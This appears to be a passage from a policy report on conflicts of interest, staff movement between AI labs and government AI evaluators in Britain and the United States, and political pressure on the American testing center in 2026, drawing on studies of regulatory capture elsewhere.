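But Kempf also found that an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank, although optimism in general did not help. According to ProMarket, Kempf's working paper also showed that departing analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

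In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) reached a similar conclusion by comparing analysts' ratings of companies they later joined with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and there was no evidence that they inflated anyone else's. The effect was small, at 0.18 to 0.23 of a notch (one step on the rating scale), according to Chicago Booth.

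The main weakness of both studies is that the analysts worked for private companies. A rating agency loses business if investors stop trusting it, while a government office that makes poor decisions may keep operating for years. Government employees could therefore be freer to grant favours than these results suggest.

### Strict lawyers and bank supervisors

The best-known evidence that the revolving door makes officials stricter comes from the SEC. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. They used three measures of how hard the lawyers had pushed: the damages the SEC collected, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

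SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that had damages, but their results were otherwise similar. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher while at the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of the study's scale of specialisation in this work, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

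This supports the human-capital hypothesis, but the study could not test for the kind of favour that patent examiners granted, because none of the lawyers joined a firm that had opposed them in a case. They may have avoided doing so because it would have looked bad, and there were plenty of other firms to join. The study therefore shows that lawyers who left were not lenient in general, but not how they would have treated a future employer.

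The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so a lawyer who persuaded her colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in the data. It did find some signs of favouritism. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive, though the few lawyers who had cases both in their last year and earlier showed no clear change. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defence firms employed more of its former lawyers. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but told The New York Times that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

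*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used CVs to study how people moved between banks and regulatory agencies. The sample contained more than 35,000 regulators, according to PBS. More people joined and left the agencies when enforcement was intense, though departures rose much less. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, they should have hired more regulators when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues think banks were more likely paying for what regulators had learned.

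But totals for a whole state are weak evidence about individual favours. If one supervisor in twenty went easy on the bank she hoped to join, the state's enforcement figures would hardly change. The study is better evidence about retention. Of the people who began working in bank regulation in 1988, 88% were still in it three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The most educated tended to leave soonest, so a ban on moving to banks might make such people harder to recruit.

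*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that between 2001 and 2015, a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than its industry's on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator as an executive. Investors might have expected either favours from regulators or better management. Evidence from the following quarter supports better management, because the firm-specific part of the share price's volatility fell by about 7.5% and the firm's borrowing fell too. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators took less action against the firm or fined it less in the two years before and after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, and would have missed a supervisor quietly letting a bank off a warning, so they concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

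Former officials can also be useful for their contacts. Emery and Faccio gathered data on 420,153 people, 12,869 firms and 187 agencies for *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They found that firms won more government contracts after hiring people who had recently left the agencies that regulated them, and that some later renegotiated contracts at the public's expense. This matters less for AI evaluators, who do not award contracts, than for the political appointees on the Revolving Door Project's list.

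Strictness does not always serve the public either. Zheng proposed a "market expansion" theory in *The revolving door*, in which officials increase the demand for the regulatory expertise they will later sell. For example, an evaluator who planned to join an AI auditing firm might recommend audits so complicated that every developer would need to hire such a firm.

### Officials who come from industry

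Most of this research is about people leaving government. For AI evaluators, hiring from industry is the more pressing problem, because UK AISI and its American counterpart have both hired people from the labs whose models they test. Fewer studies cover such hiring, and their findings conflict.

Two older studies found that Federal Communications Commission members who had worked in broadcasting were more sympathetic to the industry. Dal Bó pointed out that the effect of their careers was hard to separate from that of their politics. deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not, but they used a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, so they could have missed a modest effect.

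The strongest evidence concerns the SEC accountants who read companies' financial statements and write to the companies about anything that looks wrong. Most of them used to work for one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most public companies. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) tested whether an accountant who had worked for, say, Deloitte was less likely to find errors when Deloitte had audited the company. They used the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and data on over 19,000 reviews.

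The study identified errors from cases in which the company later corrected its accounts. Review teams with a connected member were about 30% less likely to catch the error. The gap is larger in a newer version of the study, which *The Accounting Review* accepted in 2026. Teams without a connected reviewer caught 32% of the errors and teams with one caught 16–19%, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*.

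Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, they accepted the company's answers more readily. They had no apparent financial reason to do this, since the company was only a client of their former employer. Toynbee suspects the bias was unconscious, which fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture better than the idea that the reviewers were seeking their next job.

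The effect was strongest in reviewers' first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. The agency seems to recognise the problem only in the first year, when reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their former employer had audited, compared with 25% in the second year.

The study covers only errors that came to light, so nobody knows whether connected reviewers also miss the others more often. The SEC did not assign reviewers at random, and it might have given connected reviewers companies whose errors were harder to spot.

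It also doesn't show that recruits from industry make worse reviewers than other people. Since 76% of the accountants who reviewed filings had ties to a big accounting firm, many of the reviewers with no tie to a company's auditor must have come from a rival firm. A former Deloitte accountant may be a good reviewer of a company audited by KPMG. The finding is a reason to keep people away from their old employers' work, and for longer than a year, but it is a weak argument against hiring them.

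The lawyers and accountants may have differed because the lawyers' work is more visible. An SEC lawyer argues in public against an opponent, and her colleagues can see whether she wins. An accountant reads documents and decides whether to ask another question, and nobody notices if she does not. An AI evaluator deciding whether to spend another two weeks attacking a model's safeguards is in much the same position as the accountant.

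### What carries over to AI evaluators

A 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, points out that the revolving door may be harmful at one agency and useful at another. Applying the patent study's 8.5 points to UK AISI would therefore be a mistake. But it is reasonable to ask whether the conditions that produced favouritism elsewhere are stronger or weaker in AI.

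SEC lawyers could leave for private practice without joining any firm they had faced in court. AI evaluators who want to work on frontier models can choose from only a few labs, and they test those labs' models. If an evaluator would happily join any of four labs, and those labs supply 80% of the models she tests, she has a possible reason to be lenient in four-fifths of her work. Patent examiners favoured firms they might have joined as well as the one they did, so having few possible employers probably makes evaluators more lenient.

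It also makes the usual remedy, restricting where staff can work next, more harmful to their incentives. Kempf suggests that barring analysts from joining companies they recently rated would harm their incentives less than barring them from joining any bank. After two years at UK AISI, an evaluator may have tested models from every leading lab, so the narrower rule would have almost the same effect as a ban on joining any of them.

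One advantage of a small field is that the engineers who might hire an evaluator may read her reports and know how good her work is. A lab that wants to find faults in its own models would be foolish to recruit someone who had missed them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann studied a million patent applications, whereas an AI evaluator may test a few dozen models a year. At the patent office's grant rate of 63%, a researcher would need about 475 decisions on possible future employers and another 475 on other firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 8.5 percentage points. An evaluator making 30 pass-or-fail findings a year would take more than 30 years to produce that many. A biased evaluator would therefore be much harder to catch, which weakens any deterrent. Each decision also matters more to the developer, which makes the developer more likely to remember who made it.

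Working in teams should limit the harm the revolving door does to AI evaluations. Several people usually work on one evaluation, whereas patent examiners decide cases almost alone and their supervisors mostly approve the results without checking. But the SEC's accountants also worked in teams, and one connected member was enough to lower the number of errors a team caught.

Moody's analysts could build a reputation for accuracy because later events showed whose ratings had been right. AI evaluators have no such later outcome to check, but they can build a reputation when they find something. If an evaluator produces a jailbreak, the labs can see how good she is, so in these cases the hope of a job there pushes towards strictness.

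When an evaluator reports that she found nothing, nobody may ever learn how hard she looked. She gains little reputation from being right, so under the human-capital hypothesis she has much less reason to be careful than when she reports a fault. A possible employer would still welcome the clean result. Favouritism is therefore most likely in clean results, which are the findings a certifier would rely on most. Trials with planted faults would restore some of this incentive, because she could then prove that she searches well.

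A patent examiner who moves from a $104,000 job to a $160,000 one gets a raise of about half. An American AI evaluator on the top federal salary might earn five times as much at a lab, including equity. The larger pay gap gives her a stronger reason to impress the labs, but it doesn't determine how she will try. At Moody's, the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate overall but also gave them an incentive to be optimistic about particular banks.

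Shares that an evaluator already owns give her a clearer incentive to be lenient than the prospect of a future job does, because their value does not depend on whether anyone admires her work. The studies of future jobs do not measure this conflict, and neither does the accountants' study, whose connected reviewers had no apparent financial stake.

Large gains may also shorten careers in government, which would matter because several of these studies found the most favouritism shortly before people left. Someone who stays two years does half her work in her last year, compared with a quarter for someone who stays four.

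This is a problem for tours of duty. A lab researcher on a two-year tour would spend all of it in the period when the SEC's accountants were most lenient towards their old firms' clients, and the second year would also be her last before returning to industry. If she has a right to return to the same lab, both effects favour the same company. None of the main studies measured round trips like this, but there are worrying cases. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* cites a 2021 New York Times report on tax lawyers from the big accounting firms who joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their former clients and then returned to their firms with promotions.

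On balance, an AI evaluator that hires from the labs should expect good work in general and some leniency towards particular companies. The least disruptive precaution is to keep former lab staff off their old employer's models throughout a short appointment. A team of 20 with four people from each of three labs would lose only four members whenever it tested one of those labs' models. The loss would matter more if one of the four were the team's only expert on biological weapons.

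This would not deal with staff's hopes of a future job, which could be at any of the labs. To address those, an evaluator could have a second team repeat a random sample of its tests, a method that worked on Gujarat's pollution auditors. It would make most sense to sample the tests that found no problem, since a successful jailbreak is itself proof of one.

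## Moves between AI labs and government

The best-documented moves between AI developers and government involve people who never tested a model. When a former prime minister joins a lab, officials publish a letter and newspapers report the move. An engineer who spent two years attacking models at UK AISI could join OpenAI without the public noticing, even though she would have had far more opportunity than the former prime minister to weaken a safety finding.

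### People who test models

UK AISI says its technical staff include "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". It does not say how many came from each, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its technical staff came from AI labs.

Departures are even harder to trace. Senior British officials who want an outside job apply to their department under the Business Appointment Rules, and the department publishes a summary of its advice. DSIT, which was UK AISI's parent department until 2026, published six of these summaries for 2025 and four for the first three months of 2026. Two of the ten officials went to Anthropic. None of the ten job titles mentions UK AISI or model testing.

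One of the Anthropic cases is James Lowe, who had worked at the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds software for officials. He left his post as Head of AI Engineering on 1 December 2025 and became a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic the next day. His case could easily be mistaken for a tester's because CAISI has used that title for its own evaluators, but labs give it to all sorts of engineers and researchers. AI Engineer's *James Lowe*, a conference biography, lists tools for public consultations, transcription and ministers' paperwork, and does not mention any work for UK AISI.

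The department set Lowe three conditions. Until he left government, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. He could not use privileged information from his time in government, and for two years he had to consult the rules before taking any other job. The department did not make him wait or ban him from lobbying. It was stricter with several other officials:

| Official and former post | New employer | Time between jobs | Limit on lobbying |
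|---|---|---|---|
| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Anthropic | None | None |
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy | Anthropic | 18 days | One year, with no contact with the government for the first three months |
| Imran Shafi, director for AI policy | Nscale, a computing company | Start date not settled | One year |
| Rosalind Trinick, director of communications | England and Wales Cricket Board | 16 days | One year |

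The department restricted lobbying for a cricket board but not for Anthropic, probably because communications directors often deal with government and engineers rarely do. McGregor's ban had a large exception that let her work on the cooperation agreement Anthropic and the government had signed in the month she left.

Lowe's conditions would not address the main worry about a departing evaluator, which is that she had gone easy on a lab's model while arranging a job there. They kept him out of "commercial discussions", which would not cover safety tests. UK AISI may have internal rules that cover this, but a department that applied only the three standard conditions would let her go on testing the lab's models until her last day.

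These decisions cannot show how often evaluators join labs. DSIT published them only for the two senior grades below director general and their equivalents, so a more junior tester's move would not appear. Some senior cases are also missing from the department's list, including that of a former Government Chief Digital Officer who took a part-time job with an AI trade body, described in the Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026). From April to September 2024, when UK AISI was less than a year old, DSIT issued no decisions.

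Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many testers left in total. Five moves to labs would be half of all departures if ten testers had left, but only 5% if a hundred had. UK AISI could settle this by publishing anonymous annual counts of the technical staff who joined from developers and of those who left for them.

### People who lead the testing bodies

Former lab employees have led UK AISI's research, while people from government have run the organisation. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led a team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had been governance lead at OpenAI, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

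Oliver Ilott, the first director of the UK AI Security Institute, moved to a senior post at DSIT. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his interim successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, who took over in August 2026, has long advised the government and also founded a start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had worked on the government's responses to Covid and the war in Ukraine.

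A director who has never worked at a lab has no former colleagues there to please, which offers some protection. But the director still depends on staff scientists to judge whether a test was thorough enough.

Neither Irving nor Leung went straight back to a lab. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons, and that he would start a non-profit for alignment research there and continue to advise UK AISI. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

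Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they illustrate that conflicts of interest can involve organisations other than labs. AISI has more than £15m to give to outside researchers. If Irving's non-profit applied for some of it, he would be advising the body considering its application. He could address that conflict by taking no part in the decision.

The American record of such moves is shorter. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, advised the British taskforce before heading AI safety at what is now CAISI. The center has had little stable leadership since. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and left within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

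### Ministers and political advisers

Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI, became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, considered the move in September 2025. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) records that he had made no decisions specific to the company as prime minister and had met its chief executive only in a group. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

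ACOBA was more concerned about his influence. It told him not to lobby the government or initiate contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, and not to advise on government contracts. It limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. These limits lasted two years from when he left office in July 2024, so they expired about ten months after the letter. The ban on using privileged information has no end date.

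Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also joined Anthropic, to work on external affairs. He had observed a meeting in May 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice letter* rated the risk that his job would look like a reward as limited, because he had not been involved in decisions about Anthropic.

Matt Clifford went further by trying to hold a public post and a job at Anthropic at the same time. Clifford helped build UK AISI's forerunner and was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science and has a commercial licence with Anthropic.

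The business department reviewed and approved Matt Clifford's chairing ARIA while working at Anthropic, on terms that included his stepping back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The minister asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

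Nobody accused Clifford of acting improperly, and ARIA does not test models. His case mainly shows that recusal may not satisfy the public when the person recused runs the organisation. A one-year cooling-off period after his advisory post would have made no difference, because he had left it 13 months earlier.

In the United States, Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. He had been the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had then worked at a think tank, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. Before that, he had proposed letting licensed private regulators oversee AI developers, including OpenAI. His move to OpenAI does not show that he designed the proposal to please the company.

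The Revolving Door Project tracks only former Biden officials, so it leaves out Ball. Its counts for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore understate the number of former officials at each company. The counts also cannot be used to calculate the rate at which former officials join these companies, because they exclude officials who went elsewhere.

*Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, examined 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is mild evidence against the idea that federal AI posts routinely turn civil servants into technology executives. But an official who came from a technology company and went back to one would also fit the finding.

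Chief AI officers do a very different job from evaluators. They oversee how their agencies use AI, often while holding another post. Five of the 17 whom FedScoop identified in *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* were also chief information officers. Labs might hire chief AI officers for their knowledge of what agencies buy, but would hire evaluators for their skill at making models fail.

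### Ian Hogarth's shares

When Ian Hogarth became chair of what is now UK AISI in June 2023, he and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed how to handle his conflicts of interest. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms, which combine most of the usual safeguards.

Hogarth disclosed his investments, and the department decided that those in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera fell directly within the taskforce's work. The department had to know about these holdings to deal with them, though disclosure alone does not remove a conflict.

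He then sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, an AI company that the department had not considered in scope. He sold them for what they had been worth when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything he did in the job while he waited for a buyer. For example, he would have received £1m for a holding worth £1m in June 2023 and £3m at the time of the sale. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

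For evaluators who own shares in a lab, selling them is a better solution than recusal. An evaluator who kept her Anthropic shares could recuse herself from evaluating Anthropic's models, but a harsh finding about OpenAI might also raise the value of her shares. To avoid a conflict of interest, she would have to recuse herself from evaluating nearly every frontier model.

Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from decisions involving the interests he kept. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, except for funds in which he was only a minority passive investor. He would also take no part in the institute's purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest.

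Hogarth also promised not to share non-public information with his outside interests, which is the hardest term to enforce. A similar promise from a tester who joins a lab would also be hard to enforce, since she cannot forget which of UK AISI's secret tests are easy to pass. The institute could replace those tests after she left, but the Zero Energy network alone took five months to build.

The published terms do not include a cooling-off period, and one would have done little while Hogarth was already working in industry. Secondments cause a similar problem. Shone (2026) reports in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, hired the senior civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and lent them straight back to do the same job. Shone calls this a potential loophole in the rules on lobbying by former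 officials.

The public can inspect Hogarth's terms because he holds a public appointment. American evaluators also declare their finances, but to CAISI on a confidential form. That protects their privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whether an evaluator who owned shares in a lab avoided testing its models.

### What the rules leave untouched

All these safeguards address individuals' personal interests, so they are most useful against bias from money and future jobs. They do much less to prevent the other three routes to capture.

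| Route | Safeguards that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money and future jobs | Disclosure, sale of shares, recusal, cooling-off periods and limits on using privileged information | Hopes of a job that nobody has yet discussed |
| Shared outlook | Recusal, slightly | Assumptions common to people from every lab |
| Control of information | None | The developer still chooses which figures and model versions to share |
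| Fear of losing access | None | The evaluator still needs the developer's consent to test its next closed model |

Limits on privileged information help reduce the influence of future lab jobs on evaluators, because they make an evaluator less valuable to a lab that wants her for what she knows about its rivals. They do not reduce developers' control of information, because they stop secrets from leaving the government but do not make developers disclose theirs.

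Irving's account of his own career shows why a shared outlook is hard to address with rules. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside AI companies. After two years at UK AISI, he called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks safety teams at the labs pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

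No disclosure form would have revealed this belief in 2023, because Irving did not yet regard it as a bias. His change of mind is encouraging, since it suggests that time away from a lab can weaken assumptions formed there. But it is one person's recollection, and it concerns which research is worth doing, not whether he would have judged DeepMind's models leniently.

A change of strategy might reduce the institute's fear of losing access, which no conflict-of-interest rule does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with the frontier companies. If its usefulness depended less on early access, it could criticise a developer at less risk to itself.

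### Whether ties have biased a finding

There is no evidence in the cases above that a staff member's ties changed a test result. This is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders who do not know who ran each test would have had little chance of finding any.

The public evidence counts against crude favouritism towards former employers. UK AISI's research leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet The New York Times reported that its staff had found weaknesses in both companies' models. But the head of its red team, Xander Davies, did not come from a lab, so his team's success is weak evidence of how former lab employees treat their old companies. Finding serious faults in a model also doesn't rule out that a team stopped looking too soon.

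### The price of stricter rules

Stricter rules would deter some of the people UK AISI and CAISSI most want to hire. Suppose a researcher could earn $1m a year at a lab, including shares, and takes a two-year job at CAISSI for about $200,000 a year. She gives up $1.6m. If she then had to wait a year on full government pay before joining a lab, she would give up another $800,000, and her knowledge of how labs train models would go out of date during the wait.

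The government could afford its share of the cost. If 20 testers a year left UK AISI for labs and the institute paid each £145,000 to wait, the bill would be £2.9m, about 4% of its £66m budget. The wait would do more harm by discouraging people from applying in the first place. It might deter a senior researcher with a family in San Francisco, even if a young engineer would accept it.

A long ban on joining labs is hard to justify for ordinary testers, because both institutes need experienced people and nobody has shown that ties to labs have distorted a finding. A ban makes more sense for those who decide what to publish about a model, because they have more influence and there are fewer of them to replace.

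For everyone else, it would be cheaper to require evaluators to report any job talks with a developer immediately and stop testing its models that day. When an evaluator left for a lab, a second team could recheck her recent clean findings on that lab's models. If six evaluators a year joined labs and two colleagues spent two weeks rechecking each one's findings, the work would take 24 person-weeks, or about half of one full-time employee's year.

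## Political control of government evaluators

In 2026, the main pressure on the American center came from its own government. Between April and November, the center lost two directors, stopped publishing some of its work and came under informal White House supervision, though much of the evidence for this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Rules on shares, recusal and cooling-off periods would not have helped, because they protect an evaluator from the companies it tests.

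### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job in April, four days after starting. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

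The Commerce Department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), which also relies on anonymous sources, reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose somebody else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The dispute with Anthropic is a better explanation for his removal than a conflict of interest. A conflict would have been a legitimate reason, because in June the government had to decide whether to block foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, and a director who had just left the company should have stayed out of that decision. But the department did not mention a conflict to Mitchell, and employers normally settle such questions before someone starts work. The administration also kept Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI,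 as the center's head of AI safety, so it was evidently not applying a general rule against people from the labs. However, a director has more power than a head of AI safety and might reasonably face a stricter test.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had spent his career in universities and government, including three years in the White House science office. He resigned after three months. The department confirmed this on 20 July without giving a reason, and an unnamed official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but nearly 16 weeks later ABC News reported that the center still had only an acting director, the head of NIST.

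### The halt in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center could still test models and work with other agencies.

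The pause was meant to last while the administration carried out an executive order President Trump had signed a week earlier. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in a letter to the White House that the order required three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

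The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The same month, the center and the UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on another Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights.

Secrecy is easier to justify for closed models than for open-weight ones, because a detailed report might show criminals what to try, whereas they can already test open-weight models themselves. But UK AISI publishes findings about American closed models, so the public can now learn more about them from the British government than from the American one. American developers might benefit from the secrecy, but there is no evidence that they asked for it, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week before the halt became public.

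Members of both parties in Congress objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the center publish as much of its research as possible, although ABC News dates the lawmakers' questions to August. On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt. He also cited reports that the center's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told the center to study both. If the reports are right, the center also stopped publishing findings that would have embarrassed China, which makes it less likely that the halt was meant only to protect American companies.

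None of these accounts shows that officials altered a result. Joint assessments offer some protection against that, because the British would have to agree to the change.

### The argument for being close to the White House

In October an anonymous White House official told the news site The Information that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a senior Commerce official added that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the center, around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

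These accounts differ in detail, and it is unclear whether the three officials have moved. But one account came from serving officials and the other from former ones, so the White House probably now directs at least part of the center's work.

The White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The events of the summer support this. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it, but Transformer reports that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead. In July the White House also left the center out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.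 Distance from the White House had not made the center independent, because the White House could still remove its director and stop its reports. The center also had little say in what the government did with its findings.

Supporters of closer ties also told the Associated Press that those ties might bring the center more money. Kratsios, one of its two new supervisors, asked Congress in July to give the center more resources. A month earlier, Cairncross, the other supervisor, had helped to stop its reports. Under both of them, the center might have more money but publish less.

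By early December the White House was coordinating AI policy through a new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. After a meeting with the administration, developers promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee will also check whether they are keeping to September's voluntary White House accord, and the developers want it to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in ABC News what role government testing has if the companies hire their own evaluators. If the White House relies on those auditors instead of the center, the center's closeness to the White House will not bring it much influence.

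Britain shows that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. Andy Burnham's government moved UK AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, as Verdict reported. Jade Leung, now the institute's vice-chair, was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was its chief technology officer. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than the American center. The institute gave the Zero Energy results to the prime minister before publishing them, and it has reported a failure of its own controls.

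But UK AISI's freedom also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in power. Ministers did not need a new law to change its name and narrow its work in 2025. Its published findings have mostly concerned companies, and its November warning about AI suited a prime minister who was calling for international action. A finding that the government's own AI project was unsafe would test that freedom more.

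A director can brief the president every week and still be independent, as long as nobody at the White House can rewrite or suppress the center's findings. The reports from October and November do not say who has that power now.

### What recruits might conclude

A researcher who leaves a lab for the center now has to guess which company the president will be angry with in two years. Her work history will still connect her to the lab even if she sells her shares and stays away from its models.

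Burns's removal could also bias the center's findings. A director who wants to keep the job has a reason to be hard on Anthropic and easy on companies the president likes, even if she has no ties to any of them. Political pressure could produce the same leniency that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent.

The halt in publication also affects more junior staff. An evaluator who plans to return to a university after two years needs published work from that time. One who hopes to join a lab is less affected, since the labs may see her findings privately. This gives the center's staff another reason to seek their next job at a lab.

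There is little evidence so far that politics has driven staff away, since the reported departures came without stated reasons and some people would have left for higher pay in any year. The center has also continued to produce some public work under its new name, including advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, published a benchmark for chemical risks in October through a partnership with the center. The center could show whether politics drove staff away by publishing anonymous totals from its exit interviews.

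### What the law could protect

No law sets out the center's duties, which is why the administration could rename and redirect it so easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June, would write the center's role into law. Transformer argues this would help insulate the center from political influence, and that the stability might attract staff. The bill would also require a study of moving the center out of NIST. Fixed terms and a right to publish would insulate the center further.

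| Safeguard | What it would protect | What it would not have prevented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory footing | The center's existence and main duties | The removal of Burns, or the halt in publication unless the law required reports |
| A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect | A director whose findings or former employer the president dislikes | The halt in publication, or the transfer of other senior staff |
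| A right to publish without White House approval | The public's access to findings | The removal of Burns |
| A move out of NIST | The center's budget, from competition with NIST's other work | Any of these events, if it remained under the president's control |

A fixed term gives an official little protection without limits on dismissal. In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, less than two years into her four-year term and hours after the bureau had published weak jobs figures. The bureau published its next monthly report on schedule, again with weak figures. Congress could bar the president from dismissing the center's director without a good reason, but the Supreme Court has restricted Congress's power to protect agency heads in this way.

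This suggests that a duty to publish may be easier to protect than a director. The duty would need an exception for details that could help attackers, and officials could use it to bring back the June halt. Congress could make that harder by, for example, requiring the center to publish a summary within 60 days unless officials explained to the congressional intelligence committees why it should stay secret.

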